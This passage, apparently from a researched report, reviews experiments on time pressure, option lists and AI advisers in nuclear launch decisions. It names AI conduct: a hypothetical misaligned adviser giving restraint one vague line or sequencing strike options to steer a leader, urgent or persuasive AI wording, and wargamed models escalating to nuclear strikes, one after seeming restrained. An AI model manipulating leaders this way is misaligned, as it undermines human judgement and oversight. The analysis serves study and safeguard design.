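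Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, measured how long people thought before acting. They analysed data from 226 American adults recruited online, with a median age of 40. Participants studied unfamiliar street maps, planned a route on each and then traced it with a mouse or trackpad. The researchers told them to take as much time as they needed to plan, and offered a five-cent bonus for each map.

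Before each map, a message chosen at random described it as urgent or not urgent. The urgent maps also displayed a red timer counting up. Neither the message nor the timer changed how much time people had. The researchers varied that separately, by giving people either 25 or 35 minutes for the whole task and by making the waits between maps shorter or longer.

| Change | Stress, on a 100-point scale | Planning time | Route length |
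|---|---:|---:|---|
| Map labelled urgent | 8.7 points higher | 12% shorter | No clear change |
| 25 minutes for the task instead of 35 | 3.9 points higher (not significant) | 8% longer (not significant) | No clear change |
| Waits of 50 seconds on average instead of 10 | 0.5 points lower (not significant) | 13% longer (not significant) | No clear change |

The urgent label made people plan faster, while actually having less time had no clear effect on planning. Participants with less time did not report feeling more pressure either. The comparison somewhat favours the label, because each person saw both kinds of label but had only one time limit, which makes a small effect of the time limit harder to detect. Participants may also have planned faster because they took the label as an instruction to hurry.

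A countdown on the screen showed the real time left throughout the task, but people still planned faster when a message told them to hurry. Showing a leader the true decision windows might therefore correct a false figure without making the leader feel less rushed. However, the countdown covered the whole task, and no map had its own deadline. A clock showing the time left for the current decision might have protected people better.

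Planning took about ten seconds on average, so the label saved people roughly one second per map, and their routes did not get longer. They may have been spending more time planning than they needed.

DeDonno and Demaree found worse decisions but did not report how long people thought. Plonski and colleagues found that people spent less time planning but chose routes that were no worse. Neither experiment shows that a false claim about time led to a worse decision by shortening deliberation. A more direct test would give everyone nine minutes to respond to a simulated warning, tell half of them that they had six, and have a decisive sensor report arrive at minute seven. Comparing how many people in each group acted before the report would show how much harm the false deadline did.

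### The Nuclear Biscuit

A virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit puts people in a situation much closer to a president's. Its designers are Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. In *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner (2020) presented the plan to use the simulation to study how people decide when land-based missiles are at risk.

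In a virtual reality simulation, the player is the US president and learns that missiles are on their way. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes an officer leading the president to a secure facility where a digital clock is counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command then tells the president that the countdown limits the time to decide. Borger, a reporter who tried the simulation, writes in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021) that he found three strike options on the desk. The mildest would have killed at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. He had trouble concentrating on the details because people were shouting at him through his earpiece and from the screens.

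Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both designers were visiting researchers, reports that they collected data between September and December 2021. The participants were Princeton students and Washington-based policy professionals. In a seminar summary, the program describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would respond to an incoming strike. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release delayed until December 2025.

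None of these descriptions includes the number of participants or how many chose each option. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an introduction to an interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds of participants launched. This figure is only a rough indication because she does not give the number of participants or separate the students from the professionals.

The project's descriptions also don't mention a group that faced the same attack without a time limit. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much time pressure contributed to a high launch rate. The shouting, the alarm and a set of papers that listed only strikes could also have pushed people towards launching. Many people might have launched even after an hour of calm thought, because they believed a nuclear attack called for retaliation.

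The designers' view of nuclear policy also shaped the scenario. According to IFSH's *Munich Security Conference*, they worked with Blair, and most of the support came from Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. The simulated call is closer to the hurried one Blair described than to the conversational one Chambers and colleagues describe. The simulation provides evidence of how people respond to that kind of pressure, but little evidence of how often a real call would involve it.

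The 15-minute deadline applies only to the silo missiles. Weiner and Kütt could use their simulation to test how much this matters by telling a random half of the participants that the deadline does not apply to submarines. If fewer people in that half launched than in the other, it would suggest people treat the shortest deadline as the deadline for the whole decision unless someone corrects them.

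### Whether leaders have the right kind of experience

Experts in some jobs make good decisions very quickly. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders seldom compared options. Usually they recognised the kind of fire, recalled a response that had worked before, imagined how it would go and acted. If nuclear leaders decide in the same way, experiments on students could greatly exaggerate the harm of a short deadline.

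Chess allows a more objective test, because strong players can judge the quality of each move afterwards. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared games played at normal speed with blitz games, in which players have only a few seconds per move. The weaker players' moves were clearly worse in blitz, while the strongest players' moves were hardly worse. But Chabris and Hearst (2003) analysed a larger set of games and found that even grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes when they played fast. Expertise seems to reduce the harm from time pressure but not eliminate it.

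In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, tried to settle when people should trust expert intuition. They agreed that the situation has to contain regular patterns and that the expert needs long practice with good feedback on which judgements were right. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions reasonably well.

A president deciding whether to launch meets neither condition. No leader has ever decided on retaliation during a real missile attack, so there are no past cases to learn patterns from. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, similarly argue that quick, intuitive thinking works well when direct experience has shaped it, but that decisions with extreme consequences outside a person's experience call for slow, careful analysis.

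Exercises could give leaders some practice, but the scriptwriter determines the feedback. If the attack in every exercise is real, leaders learn to treat a warning as the start of a war. More practice would make them faster and more confident, but no better at spotting a false alarm. To build the kind of judgement that Klein's commanders had, exercises would have to include false warnings, and attacks in which waiting turned out well.

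The officers who run the warning system have a stronger claim to expertise than a president does. The American false alarms gave them repeated practice at recognising stray signals and faulty equipment, but none at recognising a real attack. Their quick judgement that a warning is false probably deserves more trust than a president's quick judgement that it is real.

Many leaders have spent decades making decisions in a hurry and judging whether their advisers are exaggerating, and this experience might help them in a nuclear crisis. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017), managers reported six ways of adapting to time pressure. Some saw it as a challenge that improved their decisions, while others thought it made their decisions worse. A president might recognise a general who always wants to act quickly, but would have had far less practice at judging an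 AI, and the way it presents advice may give no hint of its reliability.

### From volunteers to heads of state

*Risk, time pressure and selection effects* argues that people whose work requires hurried decisions may have chosen it because it suits their tastes and skills, in which case average laboratory results would not apply to them. Presidents have come through campaigns and earlier crises, and someone who copes badly with pressure would be less likely to reach the office. However, voters do not choose presidents for their ability to question a missile warning, and a leader who is comfortable deciding quickly may be less inclined to ask for more time.

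Averages also hide large differences between people. In the map experiment, Plonski and colleagues attributed about 61% of the variation in stress to differences between participants. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) cites research in which people who favoured harsh domestic policies, such as the death penalty, were also more willing to support using nuclear weapons. Only one person makes the decision in an American crisis, so the average effect of a false deadline is a poor guide to how that person would respond. An AI that had advised the same leader for months might predict much better than any psychologist whether urgency would affect that leader's decision.

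Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen these effects. A president has much more reason than someone playing for a five-cent bonus to question whether a message about urgency is true, and has staff who can check. But a president, who might have just learned that the capital was about to be destroyed, would also be far more frightened than Keinan's students were. Experimenters cannot ethically create that much fear, so the evidence doesn't show which influence would be stronger.

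Most of these experiments also measured decisions that took seconds. That may be a fair match for the last part of a missile warning, when a leader has a few minutes and several people are talking at once, but not for a regional crisis that lasts a week. Over several days, people can sleep, consult others and recover from the first shock, as Kennedy's advisers did in 1962, but an AI adviser can also keep repeating a false forecast.

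Research on nuclear decisions is still too scattered to fill these gaps. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published since the Cold War and found 256 that reported how people respond to nuclear weapons (*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*). They saw renewed interest in the subject but few signs that one-off studies were developing into a coordinated field.

Being told to hurry can affect people even when the time available has not changed, and this is the finding most likely to apply to leaders. It held for students playing cards and for adults of all ages planning routes, and nothing in the research on expertise suggests that high office would remove the effect. The experiments are much less likely to predict how large the effect would be in leaders, or whether haste would make them more or less inclined to launch.

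Researchers could test the claim on people who might join a nuclear conference call. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that more than 30 senior congressional staff, along with representatives of both parties, tried the simulation over a few days in January 2022. This was a demonstration, and the group was too small for a simple experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as DeDonno and Demaree's, researchers would need about 150 people, half of them given a false deadline. Fewer would be enough if each official faced several warnings, some with true deadlines and some with false, but an official who noticed the first false deadline would probably distrust the rest.

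## Experiments on leaving options off the list

Players in The Nuclear Biscuit could refuse to launch, but the papers on the virtual desk listed only three strikes. Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants up to that point had picked one of the three, and that very few had decided not to respond. Riles's figure of two-thirds leaves room for more refusals, so the two accounts may cover different participants. To find out how much the list influenced these choices, researchers have to change which options it includes and keep everything else the same.

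### Adding "do not launch"

Weiner and Kütt tried this in a survey experiment with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Astrid Kause and with Daniel Post, a naval officer who used to train nuclear strike advisers at Strategic Command. They have not published the paper, *Choosing to use nuclear weapons*. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, still listed it as a manuscript in early 2026, so the results are known only from what the researchers have said about them.

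CISAC's *What Have Survey Experiments Taught Us About Decisions to Use Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a summary of a talk at Stanford University, reports that more people chose not to launch when researchers listed that option beside three nuclear options. Weiner said in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* that the extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. She concluded that these people had wanted to hold back all along, but lacked the presence of mind in a crisis to reject all three strikes and ask for something else.

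If she is right, leaving restraint off the list matters most for a reluctant leader, who chooses the mildest strike because nothing milder is listed. A leader set on a large strike would probably choose it whether or not restraint was listed.

The result means less if people who saw only strikes had no way to refuse. If they had to tick one of three boxes, adding a fourth for refusal would have produced refusals whatever they had been thinking. Weiner's explanation implies that they could refuse, and Slovic and colleagues write that "most" people chose some form of retaliation when the list had no option to refuse, which suggests that a few did not. But none of the accounts describes how someone could refuse, or gives percentages or the number of participants. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is unknown.

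An earlier experiment roughly indicates how large such an effect could be. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, the political scientists Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 Americans, or end the war with a nuclear strike on a city. About 56% favoured the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% if it would kill two million. In another version, described by The Harvard Crimson (2017), people could also choose a diplomatic option that would work equally well. Just over 40% chose it, and about 40% still preferred the nuclear strike.

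The diplomatic option therefore seems to have drawn some people away from the strike, although these percentages come from separate groups. Listing a peaceful option gives a leader the chance to choose it, but a large share of people still chose the strike, even though diplomacy promised the same result without the killing.

### Adding a smaller strike

Slovic, Post and three other researchers used the same imaginary war for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. The sample had about equal numbers of men and women, and of Republicans and Democrats.

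Participants read a mock news story in which Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and the United States had invaded. The Americans were going to win, but more of their soldiers would die in the fighting. The number of further deaths varied from 100 to 40,000, and one version of the story gave no number. The president was considering a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to end the war sooner. About half the participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest read that it would kill two million.

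Everyone first chose between the ground war and the one strike they had read about. Later in the survey, they learned that the military had revised its plan and was considering two targets in the city. They chose again, this time between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill two million.

| | Saw the smaller strike first | Saw the larger strike first |
|---|---:|---:|
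| Chose the only strike offered in the first question | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose the smaller strike in the second question | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Chose the larger strike in the second question | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| **Total for nuclear use in the second question** | **32.2%** | **40.0%** |
| People who moved from the ground war to a strike | 43 | 176 |
| People who moved from a strike to the ground war | 36 | 23 |

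These figures cover 2,453 people. They exclude participants who were given a version of the story in which the strike would have saved only some of the soldiers, as well as a few others.

Adding the smaller strike raised support for nuclear use by about 12 percentage points among people who had first seen only the larger one. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because someone can consistently refuse to kill two million people and accept killing 100,000. But when the other group was offered only the smaller strike, 31.6% accepted it, four points more than accepted the larger one. If people had judged each strike on its own, adding the smaller one should have brought support to about 32%, but support reached 40%.

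The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and by the second question both groups had the same three options. The eight-point gap between them is too large to be due to chance, so it must come from what each group had seen before. A leader's choice could therefore depend on the order in which options arrive as well as on which ones are on the final list.

### Why the researchers do not call it a decoy effect

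People find it hard to grasp a large death toll without another to compare it with. In the first question, a strike that killed 20 times as many civilians had only slightly less support. When people see the two strikes side by side, the difference is obvious, and killing 100,000 people can start to seem merciful. One participant who chose the smaller strike wrote that "it's kind of like a bargain". The researchers call this comparative evaluation, which means judging an option by comparing it with another.

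In the better-known decoy effect, a seller instead adds an option that few people will buy to make another one look good. The decoy has to be worse than the option it promotes. In Scientific American's example, a cinema sells a medium popcorn for $7.50 mainly so that the large at $8 seems like a good deal.

The people who saw the smaller strike first gave the decoy effect a fair test, because the option added for them, the larger strike, killed far more civilians for the same military benefit. Adding it had very little effect, and only 39 of the 839 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. Another 36 people gave up on nuclear use altogether, some of them apparently shocked by seeing both death tolls together, and 45 moved up to the larger strike. For the people who saw the larger strike first, the added option was a lesser evil rather than a decoy, because it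 was the better of the two strikes and they chose it.

The researchers have not used these terms consistently. The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes the rise to 40% as consistent with a decoy effect, and Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026) call it a decoy effect outright in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*. The distinction still matters in practice, because an extreme option that nobody wanted did little harm in this experiment, while a milder strike offered after a leader has rejected a larger one is more worrying. Staff would do well to compare that milder strike with not striking at all.

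People's stated reasons fit this explanation. Of the 169 people who moved from the ground war to the smaller strike after first seeing the larger one, 82% said it mattered to them that killing 100,000 was better than killing two million. Yet 49% of the 169 also gave weight to the feeling that nuclear weapons should never be used. They answered after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. The same problem affects *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025), which found that the explanations people wrote after a similar choice varied with the choice they had made.

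### What an adviser controls

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns that advisers could, consciously or not, manipulate a leader's decision through the list of options. The paper describes its result as especially troubling because real nuclear options might be presented to a leader as a ladder, from limited strikes to very large ones.

An advisory AI could produce the same effect without any intent to mislead. If it drafted a large strike, then a smaller one when the leader objected, each new draft would look like an improvement on the last. The leader might approve a strike they would have refused if it had come first. Tools that keep generating and re-ranking options as a crisis develops would do this routinely.

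Leaving the smaller strike off the list would not solve the problem, because it could increase civilian deaths. Post and colleagues stress that 37.4% of the people who first saw the larger strike changed their preference once the smaller one was available, but more than half of them switched from the larger strike to the smaller. If the military had carried out each participant's choice, the average number of civilians killed by nuclear weapons would have been three-quarters lower with the smaller strike available, even though more people chose a nuclear strike. That calculation ignores the chance that any nuclear strike leads to others. Still, an honest adviser would have good reason to show the smaller strike to a leader determined to use nuclear weapons, although showing it to a hesitant leader could lead to their use in a war that was already being won.

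An adviser can also change how the alternative to a strike looks. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the story gave no number for American losses in the ground war, and 50% when it included a forecast of 40,000 deaths. The theory of agenda control would predict this difference. How the story expressed the losses probably mattered too, since more people supported a strike that would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than one that would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives.

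The experiments suggest that adding a strike to the list of options can raise nuclear use, while adding a way to hold back can lower it. An adviser who wanted a launch could therefore make one more likely by leaving out options for restraint, and more likely still by offering a strike that looked moderate beside the others.

### How well this carries over to a missile warning

The survey about Iran had no time limit, and it concerned a war that the United States could win without nuclear weapons. A president facing a missile warning would have minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The choice between a ground war and a first strike tests the same habits of comparison, but the percentages would certainly be different in a missile warning.

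The list might matter more under time pressure, because a hurried leader has less chance to think of options that are not on it. Adding a line about restraint at the bottom of the page could help less if a frightened leader, like Keinan's students, chose before reading that far.

The participants were members of the public. Post and colleagues argue that presidents and generals have the same human brains as everyone else, and that expertise does not protect anyone from misleading comparisons. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it on leaders. When the researchers described a serious military escalation against the United States to a sample of military officers, 89% said they would feel very angry and only 29% said they would feel very afraid. Angry people tend to underestimate risks and take more of them, and people calmly filling in a survey at home are not in that state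 of mind.

Another weakness is that everyone answered the question with one strike before the question with two, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. However, the group that saw the smaller strike first also answered twice, and its total barely moved. It is harder to rule out that the people who first saw the larger strike took the revised plan as a concession. The military appeared to have listened to their worries about civilians, so they may have felt they should compromise in return. An adviser's second draft might well have the same effect in a real crisis, but then the cause would be the adviser's apparent flexibility as well as the comparison between death tolls.

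Secondary accounts have also exaggerated the findings. About 70% of all the choices in the survey were for the ground war, but NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* describes the strike that would kill 100,000 people as the most common choice in every version.

Neither experiment tested an option such as verifying the warning or calling the adversary, which is the largest gap in their evidence on deliberation time. The diplomatic option in Sagan and Valentino's survey comes closest, but it would have ended the war rather than just postponed a decision. The published accounts also contain nothing on whether people thought for longer when they had more options. However, "do not launch" does buy time in practice, because the submarines could still fire later. The evidence that more people choose it when it is listed therefore indirectly suggests that leaving it out could cut deliberation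 short.

People may also treat options that appear late in a decision differently from those listed at the start. In *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, Mintz, Geva and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-policy choices in which new options appeared along the way. They suggested that people decide in two stages, starting by screening the options. If leaders do the same, a suggestion to wait could come after they have ruled out waiting.

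### Putting restraint on the page

Slovic and colleagues propose that the papers a president receives show "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. They would also add non-nuclear responses and ways to signal that the United States wants to calm the crisis. Weiner wants the option not to launch to have "equal visual and audio support", so that an officer explains it aloud as fully as the strike options.

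Listing the option not to launch could affect a president's decision even though the president already knows it exists. Weiner accepts that a president can always decline, but replies that people in a crisis forget things they had told themselves to remember, and that advisers may not bring the option up. In her account of the experiment, people who would have preferred not to launch picked a strike when no one had listed the alternative.

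Her reply is more convincing for some options than for others. A president is unlikely to forget that they can refuse, but could easily be unaware that a radar report is due in three minutes or that submarines could still retaliate tomorrow. Even Kennedy, who had days to think in 1962, heard about a blockade as a middle course because McNamara raised it.

An option labeled only "do not launch" could also mislead. During a missile attack, it might mean waiting to see whether warheads land, retaliating later from submarines, or never retaliating. A president who took it to mean surrender would probably skip it. The entry would need to list the forces that would survive and how long the president could wait to use them. A "pause and verify" entry would need to include the next check and when its result is due.

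Weiner sees no harm in requiring the option. The new page would still contain every strike, and the president can already refuse to launch, so defenders of deterrence have little reason to worry that an enemy who learned of the page would expect a weaker response. A fairer criticism is that no list is neutral, since giving restraint a prominent place will steer some leaders towards it, just as leaving it out steers them away. The case for including it is that a president who waits too readily can often still retaliate, while nobody can call back a missile.

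A misaligned AI could follow the rule and still defeat its purpose, for instance by describing the strikes in detail and giving restraint one vague line. A list of time-buying options agreed before the crisis would prevent this only if the AI could not edit, shorten or move the entries. Staff could then quickly spot a missing or altered entry without working out the AI's intent.

In a crisis that lasts for days, a leader doesn't have to depend on one list. Post told NTI that a president gains little from deciding alone when time is not critical, and that the rules could require consultation with the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. Any of them could point out an option the AI had left off.

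## Experiments with AI advisers and simulated nuclear crises

Colleagues can point out an option the AI left out only if they look beyond what it gave them, and people often don't. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, and they were studying it in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

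In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested whether people trust AI too little or too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Many leaders and aides probably know a little about AI, which was the riskiest level of knowledge in this experiment.

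The AI in that experiment only suggested an answer. Current models can also argue for an answer and vary how urgent or certain they sound.

### Urgent and confident wording

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of urgent wording in AI advice. They gave 120 volunteers, with an average age of about 29, twelve tasks with advice from an AI. Some replies were neutral, while others had similar content but appealed to authority, majority opinion, the common good, or to fear, scarcity and time pressure.

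The researchers combined people's compliance, trust and emotional reactions into a single score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that the AI had more influence. Fearful or urgent replies averaged 0.53 and neutral ones 0.22. The score rose from 0.37 for mildly urgent wording to 0.69 for the strongest. Appeals to authority had the highest average, at 0.58. An AI inside a nuclear command system would have both authority and an urgent subject.

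The combined score makes the result hard to interpret, because frightened people would score higher even if they followed the advice no more often. Asif and colleagues also recorded the volunteers' decision times, which would have been more useful, but didn't report them. Some of the published statistics also conflict. The paper gives 0.41 as the share of variation that the wording explains, but its test result implies about 0.19. It also gives both 0.71 and 0.90 for the correlation between the strength of the wording and the score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that urgent wording influences people, and it doesn't establish how much, or whether they decide sooner.

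A larger experiment suggests that strong persuasion can slow people down. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 adults online to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw an AI's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

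People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive wording didn't increase reliance any further, but it made people much slower to answer, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen. They may have been rereading the text or wondering whether to believe it.

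An AI that pleads for a quick decision could therefore make a leader stop and think, while one that calmly gives reasons might meet less resistance. Staff who watch only for alarming language would miss the calm version. However, the explanations in this experiment honestly supported the AI's predictions, nobody faced a deadline, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A leader would get no such feedback before deciding whether to launch. Danry and colleagues (2025) tested dishonest explanations and found that they changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

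Wording can also unintentionally convey too much certainty. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own estimate of its certainty. A command centre could require an AI adviser to match its wording to its estimated certainty, using fixed numerical meanings for words such as "likely", as some intelligence agencies do in their reports.

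### Less checking when time is short

People give an AI's advice somewhat more weight when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made judgements in a pathology task with and without an AI's help. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it.

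Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile warning reflects a real attack, and an AI puts the chance at 60%. If the officer gives the AI's estimate the average weight of 0.48 found without time pressure, the officer's own estimate would rise by 24 percentage points, to 34%. The average weight under time pressure, 0.54, would add only three more points, bringing it to 37%. A wrong estimate from the AI would therefore mislead the officer almost as much without time pressure.

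Participants who were more confident in their own judgement beforehand relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A leader who feels sure after consulting an AI may therefore have checked its advice less carefully than one who still has doubts.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who answered the same questions without AI suggestions did better. When the AI gave its reasoning instead of just a label, the tutors were no longer clearly better than the online participants at resisting its mistakes. An experienced warning officer might likewise find it easier to reject a bare alert than one that comes with a plausible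 argument.

Beyond these experiments, *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. Its researchers considered the effect well enough established to use it to check a new measure of reliance on AI. They gave some people one hour for a programming task and others four, expecting a valid measure to be higher in the one-hour group.

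These experiments didn't test whether a false deadline reduces checking as much as a real time limit does. The effects could differ, because a time limit doesn't necessarily make people feel rushed (discussion of urgency in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Measures that make people check an AI's advice more can take up time. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), a permanent reminder not to rely too much on the AI tended to help people judge when to follow it. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. In a regional crisis that lasts for days, the delay would hardly matter. To prepare for a missile attack, staff would do better to test the AI in advance and give the leader a few simple rules about which outputs to trust.

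### AI in a simulated crisis room

Nearly all of these participants were ordinary volunteers making low-stakes decisions. The European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, brought together people with more relevant experience for a workshop, including former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups at the workshop worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times.

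In the first round, participants had ordinary intelligence updates, diplomatic options and one another's advice. The organisers then added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The last round kept these and added an AI-based tool that flagged points where bias might affect the decision.

Groups of participants took the AI's output as confirmation when it agreed with what they already thought. When it disagreed, they were more likely to set it aside than to investigate. Few groups recalled asking what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. If leaders behave the same way, a misaligned AI would have the most influence over a leader who already wanted to act, and it would be hard for an honest AI to slow that leader down.

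Several groups thought decision-support tools could act as "temporal anchors", with the timing of their alerts, as well as the content, setting the pace of a discussion. This would fit the laboratory finding that a faster pace makes people feel rushed. Participants also worried that thinking about the worst case would crowd out moderate options or options that would give leaders more time, because a leader might fear being remembered for hesitating.

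The workshop is more useful for suggesting what to test than for establishing how often these effects occur. The groups imagined how the tools would affect the pace of a real crisis, and the organisers did not measure that effect. Pogrebna and Paul report no tally of the groups' decisions, so readers can't tell whether the bias warnings changed anyone's choice. The participants also knew the subject was bias, and by the last round they had already worked through the same crisis twice.

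### Models playing leaders against a deadline

What an AI tends to recommend when time appears to be running out matters even if people check its advice carefully. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three models in charge of fictional nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

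On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. The eight conciliatory actions had negative numbers, returning all forces to their original positions was 0, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

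Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most under deadlines. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. By Payne's count, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The table compares the three models' average actions and wins. The wins exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

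| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive on average with a deadline as without one, while GPT-5.2 became more aggressive with a deadline and rose to about their level. The deadline therefore seems to have removed a restraint that only GPT-5.2 had shown, and the results don't suggest that every model becomes more aggressive when time is short.

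GPT-5.2 sometimes changed its behaviour very late. In one 20-turn game, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on turn 19. An evaluator who had stopped watching at turn 18 would have judged it restrained. The model escalated even though it had written on turn 13 that time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

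No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which included small symbolic gestures and proposing a ceasefire. The mildest action any model chose, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a deadline arrived, the side with more territory won. A model therefore had little to gain from concessions, whereas a real leader might gain a great deal from a ceasefire. The models also had no way to pause and verify a warning, so the games can't show whether they would have done so if they could.

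### How much of the change came from the deadline?

Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and those without, and acknowledges that this design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. The open-ended games were about keeping allies' trust and about a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games included a race for minerals, a military standoff, a threat to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear first strike. Some of the instructions for the deadline games also encouraged action, apart from the deadline itself. The first-strike instructions, for example, included a warning that hesitation meant annihilation.

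One observation does suggest that the deadline itself contributed to escalation. Payne reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to calm the first-strike crisis, even though it had been instructed that survival required striking first. It escalated once the deadline was enforced. Payne gives no figures for this comparison, so the finding is promising but still needs a controlled test.

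The simulation also included random accidents, which drew much of the criticism of the study. Whenever a model chose an action at least as aggressive as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. Accidents never made an action milder, and 86% of games had at least one. Both all-out nuclear attacks attributed to GPT-5.2 were accidents. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and the campaign of strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

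These two accidents also raised GPT-5.2's median peak in the deadline games. Replacing them with the model's own choices lowers it from 900 to about 790. That is still far above 175, so the accidents account for only a small part of the difference.

GPT-5.2 may not have used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, as claimed, because some of the games counted may have involved only a threat of a much larger attack. Payne counts any action ranked at 450 or above, which includes threats to strike cities, ranked at 850 and 950. GPT-5.2 won one of its standoff games with such a threat.

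A deadline in these games also differs from a decision window in a real crisis. The deadline made defeat final on a known turn, which gave the losing side a reason to gamble, but it didn't reduce the time the models had to think about each move. A president who is about to lose the ability to launch silo missiles can still launch missiles from submarines, and so isn't in the position of a player on the last turn.

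The three models played leaders rather than advisers, and newer models have since replaced them. Even so, the study suggests how an honest AI adviser could go wrong. If staff tell it that the silo deadline is the deadline for the whole decision, it may recommend a more aggressive action than it would with the correct one. The leader would then hear both the false deadline and a recommendation influenced by it.

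AI models may also respond more to being told that time is short than to seeing how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), AI agents negotiated with one another under a real time limit. They reached more deals when they were reminded every turn that the deadline was close, without being told how much time remained, than when they received a countdown. The people planning map routes had likewise responded to an urgent label even though they had a countdown on the screen.

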